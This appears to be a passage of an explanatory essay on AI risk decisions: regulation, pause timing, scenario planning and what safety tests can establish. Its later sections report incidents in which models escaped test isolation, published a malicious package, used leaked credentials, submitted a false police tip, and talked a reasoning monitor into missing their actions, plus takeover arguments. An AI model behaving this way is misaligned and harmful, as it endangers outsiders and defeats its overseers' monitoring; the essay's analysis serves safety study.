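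A regulator may also not know what the developer is learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They worry most about rare, extreme harms, because each period without a disaster makes developers slightly more optimistic. Suppose a developer will continue if the probability of harm is below 30%, but the regulator would continue only if it is below 10%. A year without a disaster that lowers the probability from 25% to 20% encourages the developer, but the regulator would still want to stop.

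The proposed solution is to charge the developer a fixed fee, then nothing more up to a hard limit on development. Below the limit, the developer has a strong incentive to respond to bad news. The regulator should change the limit only when its own beliefs change, so it needs its own expertise and evidence.

### When the first failure could be final

All these rules assume that somebody will be able to act on the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they think building it would almost certainly kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

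This argument can be persuasive even if disaster is unlikely. If the damage were 1,000 times the yearly benefit, Gans's formula would allow adoption only if the probability of harm were below 0.19%, even though the formula assumes people could still withdraw the AI afterwards.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that never building it is also deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if it went well. If r is the risk that everyone dies, launching immediately is better than never launching when

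(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. But this leaves out the option of making the technology safer first. A year's delay costs each person about a one in 40 chance of dying before the launch. If safety research reduces r by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until r falls to about 20%. Starting from 50%, that takes about nine years.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a new AI system is built, when researchers can study it directly. If he is right, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best launch date depends on the results.

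Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader complains that the calculation ignores almost all the moral and practical problems, but that people will still quote it in favour of speed. The reply is that the calculation was meant as only one part of a fuller view. Bostrom counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would justify a longer wait, because they would lose everything in an extinction and comparatively little from a delay.

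### What a pause has to achieve

A pause reduces risk mainly through what safety researchers learn during it, and nobody has measured how much that is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator that makes two promises. The monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI will never exceed a ceiling, and no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.)

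In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk 5.8 times. This takes 17.2 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. The deadline is 30 months, 12 more than development would take at full speed. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both keep the risk under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

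One policy that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then repeat the original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so repeating the path takes an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

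If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, it could keep both promises with a policy that reduced customers' loss to 4.1%. Evidence about safety research is therefore valuable in itself. The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the reasoning rather than predict the risk.

Slowing down without learning anything can raise the risk, because it leaves dangerous models in use for longer. One proposal would reserve fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety, which would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

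Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. In Gan's basic scenario, pausing immediately is best. Starting about nine months later is best only if, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Bostrom's case for a late pause also depends on research becoming more productive once the final system exists.

Competition limits how long one country can pause alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would catch up in about a year, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes the same figure in its model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead rival countries to a moratorium if each expected uncontrolled superintelligence to harm it more than winning the race would benefit it. According to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord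 thinks agreement will become easier if progress is gradual, because people will be able to see the danger in existing systems.

### Preparing for harm and setting triggers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that if AI does spread this slowly, drastic restrictions would do harm, partly by concentrating control of AI in a few organisations. They would prefer governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research and monitoring how people use AI, and to build resilience so that society can withstand harms it fails to predict.

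Resilience measures include stronger infrastructure, better cybersecurity and institutions that can respond quickly. They help against many kinds of attack or accident, including some unrelated to AI, so they are worth having under a wide range of hypotheses. They also change how much evidence a government needs. If they reduced the damage in Gans's example from 3 to 2, the highest acceptable probability of harm for a single decision would rise from 33% to 50%. But resilience is little use against a disaster that nobody survives, which Yudkowsky and Soares would say is the case that matters.

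A third approach is to agree now on restrictions that apply only if certain evidence appears. For instance, a company might have to strengthen its security before releasing any model that gives useful help with biological weapons. Such a rule places little burden on companies if the danger never appears, and it lets governments settle their response before a crisis. It works only if the warning comes before the harm and the government can enforce the restriction in time. Whether the warning comes early enough depends partly on what tests of a single model can show.

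For most harms, governments can take some precautions early and still learn from how AI is used. They can invest in cybersecurity, limit the first release of a risky model and set triggers for stricter rules. The two approaches conflict when a system's first serious failure might be irreversible. A lack of past disasters is then weak evidence of safety, and there is a good case for requiring evidence of safety before anyone builds or releases such a system.

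### Laws that buy evidence

Some recent American laws impose few direct limits on AI but require companies to produce information about it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York will require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework explaining how they manage the worst risks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

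Incident reports are one way to learn from use, but some will arrive late. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the law's list of incidents includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, when either leads to death or injury. A loss of control that hurt nobody could be just as informative, but it would not meet that definition.

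The reports are also exempt from New York's public records law. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outside researchers from looking for patterns. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests a compromise in which states would exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

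Reports are useful only if someone can act on them, and New York is still building the capacity to do so. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The governor has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

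A year without a serious report of harm should be only slightly reassuring. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, it lowers the probability of a coming disaster from 20% to 19.2%.

Audits can find weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the requirement does not start until 2028.

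## How should AI developers weigh scenarios against test results?

Like governments, AI developers must decide whether to act before they have the evidence, but they also choose which tests to run. They have to plan for how hard it might be to make advanced AI safe, and then decide how much a good test result should change the plan.

### Spreading effort across scenarios

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, described a way to plan for three kinds of scenario in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

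Rather than assume that any one of these scenarios was right, Anthropic proposed a portfolio of research, partly on ways to make AI safer and partly on ways to measure how safe it is. Safer methods matter most in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, those methods would fail, but good measurements would help convince the rest of the world of the danger.

Anthropic gave no probabilities, but some invented ones show how a developer could divide 100 researchers.

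| Scenario | Probability | Value of research if true | Probability × value | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 40% | 10 | 4 | 79 |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The most likely scenario gets only one of the 100 researchers, because research makes little difference if AI is going to be safe anyway. The last column assumes that a team must be four times as large to achieve twice as much. If results grew in proportion to team size, the best plan would put all 100 researchers on the intermediate scenario. Uncertainty about the scenarios therefore justifies spreading researchers across them only when each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before.

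A developer can divide its researchers among scenarios, but it must either release a model or not. For decisions like a release, Anthropic adopted a stricter rule, which was to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. This rule is closer to Bengio's cautious guardrail than to averaging over scenarios.

Anthropic has acknowledged that a pessimistic scenario may look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. Suppose a developer gives a pessimistic scenario a probability of 10%, and today's models would behave well with a probability of 90% in that scenario and 95% otherwise. Seeing good behaviour then lowers the probability of the pessimistic scenario only to 9.5%.

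A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders have not followed the rule, because they have publicly expressed strong optimism about controlling AI. Anthropic never specified how much evidence would be enough, so the claim is hard to settle.

Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals with deadlines, and regular risk reports. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its in-house method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. Anthropic met the goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

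The August *Risk Report* (2026) splits the danger into separate hypotheses and gives each a likelihood in words. One is that a model has a severe, undetected misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions) that runs through all its behaviour. Anthropic rates this "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, work with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each line of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support the stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

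### Fixing the response in advance

Developers can also set their own triggers for stronger safeguards, like those suggested for governments. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

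A commitment of this kind combines averaging and observing, like the drug regulator's plan for each result of its laboratory test. The developer averages when it sets the threshold. Suppose safeguards cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the probability of danger is above 2%, so the developer should commit to using them after any result that leaves the probability above that level.

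A developer that commits to thresholds early decides before it has a finished model to sell, and gives outsiders a commitment to check. But the thresholds may rest on poor guesses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A revision may correct a bad threshold or excuse a company from an inconvenient one, and it is easier to trust if the company makes it before seeing the test results.

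Some safeguards take so long to build that a developer can't wait for a test to show that it needs them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, basing the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

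Developers must also decide what to do when tests are inconclusive. Under a threshold rule, work continues unless a test finds danger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes the opposite default for its most advanced models, whose training would continue only after someone had documented why it was safe. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of ability brings complexity that makes a rigorous argument difficult.

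### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

So if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a clean run would happen at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this an upper bound of 0.1% with 95% confidence. For any large number n of clean trials, the bound is about 3/n.

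A bound of 0.1% may not be very reassuring, because it allows up to 1,000 failures a day if people use the model a million times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. Since people tend to neglect rare events they have not seen, they may find 3,000 successes more impressive than they should.

The trials must also be independent. If the developer ran 30 different prompts 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way on the same prompt, the developer has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

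Even 3,000 independent trials provide evidence only about conditions like those in the trials. A model that is safe in short conversations may not be safe when it works alone for 30 hours, and developers can't find out by testing it in more short conversations.

### Averaging over whether the tests work

A developer can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% prior probability that a model is dangerous, and a set of tests catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and pass, and 10 of the 100 dangerous ones also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10/910, or about 1.1%, chance of being dangerous.

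Now suppose there is a 30% chance, whether or not the model is dangerous, that the tests can't detect this kind of danger at all. If b is that chance and s is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch when they do work, then

P(clean | dangerous) = (1 − b) × (1 − s) + b

This comes to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37. So 37 of the 100 dangerous models pass, and the probability of danger after a clean result is 37/937, or 3.9%. (Mixing 1.1% and 10% in the proportions 70 to 30 gives only 3.8%, because it overlooks that a clean result is itself slight evidence that the tests don't work.)

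The difference matters for the safeguards that cost 1 and are worth having above 2%. If the developer trusts the tests, it can leave the safeguards out after a clean result. This reduces its average cost from 1 to 0.59, so the tests are worth 0.41. With a 30% chance that the tests don't work, it should use the safeguards whatever the result, so the tests are worth nothing for this decision. The same is true whenever that chance exceeds about 9%.

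Running more tests of the same kind helps little. A second clean result from tests with the same blind spot lowers the probability of danger only from 3.9% to 3.3%. If the second set of tests uses a different method, with an independent 30% chance of not working, the probability falls to 1.5%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore look for tests that would fail for different reasons.

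The best source for the 30% is the record of how often earlier tests missed dangers that were discovered later, since the clean results can't provide it.

### How well tests predicted behaviour in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

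In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that none of this was real, despite clear evidence that it was. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that it was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

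Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It then built simulated versions of this and two other situations, with these results for four of its models:

| Model | Severely harmful act in an impossible hacking exercise | Tried to escape its isolated environment | Copied an attack on another company |
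| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A developer that ran only the third test would have seen no problem with any of the models. A developer that ran only the second would have thought Mythos 5.1 was safe and Sonnet 4.6 was the worst.

The percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also expressed a belief that the situation was in some way fake, and it was correct this time. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use either.

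Random sampling would not have solved the problem. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads a model to do something severely harmful 82% of the time. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would still have a 78% chance of finding no such harm.

Tests can also be too noisy to guide a choice between two models. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task has no legitimate solution, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much easier to work with, so Anthropic chose it, but now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake.

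A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may share the model's errors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Other safeguards would have done better, including new monitors that block actions as they happen.

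### When the test does harm

Testing caused these incidents. The testers had removed the safeguards that the released versions have, so that they could measure how dangerous the models were. OpenAI describes a similar failure of its own in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

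Ordinary tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model used a form to send the police a made-up sighting. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but nobody had thought to rule out submitting forms.

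The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world effects. But the police bore the risk of a test that gained them nothing, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. OpenAI's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes similar precautions. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Observation of this kind takes a lot of compute, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

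Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like real use, so the test may be less informative. In the safeguards example, suppose a test on the live internet has a 5% chance of missing the relevant kind of danger altogether, and an offline version has a 15% chance. The live test is then worth 0.19, and the offline test is worth nothing. The live test is therefore worth running only if its expected harm, including harm to outsiders, is less than 0.19. A more realistic simulation would be better than either, but as Anthropic found, it is hard to build one that a model mistakes for the real world.

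### Does the first dangerous model have to be safe on the first attempt?

So far the developer could test the model it was worried about. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that this will not be possible when it matters most.

1. Researchers develop and test their safety methods on AI that is too weak to defeat humanity.
2. At some point they must rely on those methods for an AI that could. This AI has options that no earlier one had, so its situation is new in the respect that matters.
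3. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it has gone.

The argument amounts to a claim that b, the chance that the tests can't detect the relevant danger, is high. With a 10% prior and b at 30%, no number of clean results can lower the probability of danger below 3.2%, even if the tests catch everything they are able to detect. With b at 90%, the limit is 9.1%. In the previous section's example, where a disaster does 1,000 times as much damage as a year's benefit, adoption was acceptable only if the probability of danger was below 0.19%. Reaching that level from a 10% prior would require b to be below 1.7%. No developer can currently justify a figure that low from its test record.

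One reply is that engineers always have to extrapolate, and if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, tests of one should be good evidence about the next. If tests had correctly predicted the behaviour of 20 successive models, Laplace's rule, used earlier for Vesuvius, would give a 95% chance that they would do so for the next. This calculation assumes that the critical step is like the others. A model might behave well until a small gain in ability makes a takeover feasible, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale among the limits of its assessment.

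Dangerous behaviour may also appear in milder forms first. Anthropic had already seen recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and it calls the 2026 incidents "warning shots". This is good evidence that weaker models can reveal a kind of failure in advance, but Anthropic's tests failed to predict its severity. The problem also did not simply grow with ability, since Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and did much less harm in the hacking exercise.

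Researchers can also make a model dangerous on purpose to see whether their tests detect it. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In the simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the normal models did. Experiments like this can show whether a test works at all and how much it catches, but only for dangers that researchers know how to create.

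The most promising reply is that safety need not depend only on the model's intentions. Isolation, monitoring and a quick shutdown might stop a model that could otherwise cause a catastrophe, and its developers could then learn from the attempt. If the model had a 10% chance of trying and the defences had a 10% chance of failing, the risk would be 1%, provided the two were independent. They may not be, as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning shows. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that defences against a superintelligence also have to work the first time. The reply is therefore much stronger for a model just past the danger point than for one far beyond it.

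The argument shows that a clean record from weaker models is not enough to justify the first critical attempt, though it does not show that the attempt will fail. A developer can improve the odds of success by taking smaller steps and by learning enough about how models work to predict their behavior in situations the developer can't test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down on similar grounds. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on the day the essay appeared that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause gives safety work time to catch up before the public can use the models,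 but the first critical attempt could come during training or internal use, before any release.
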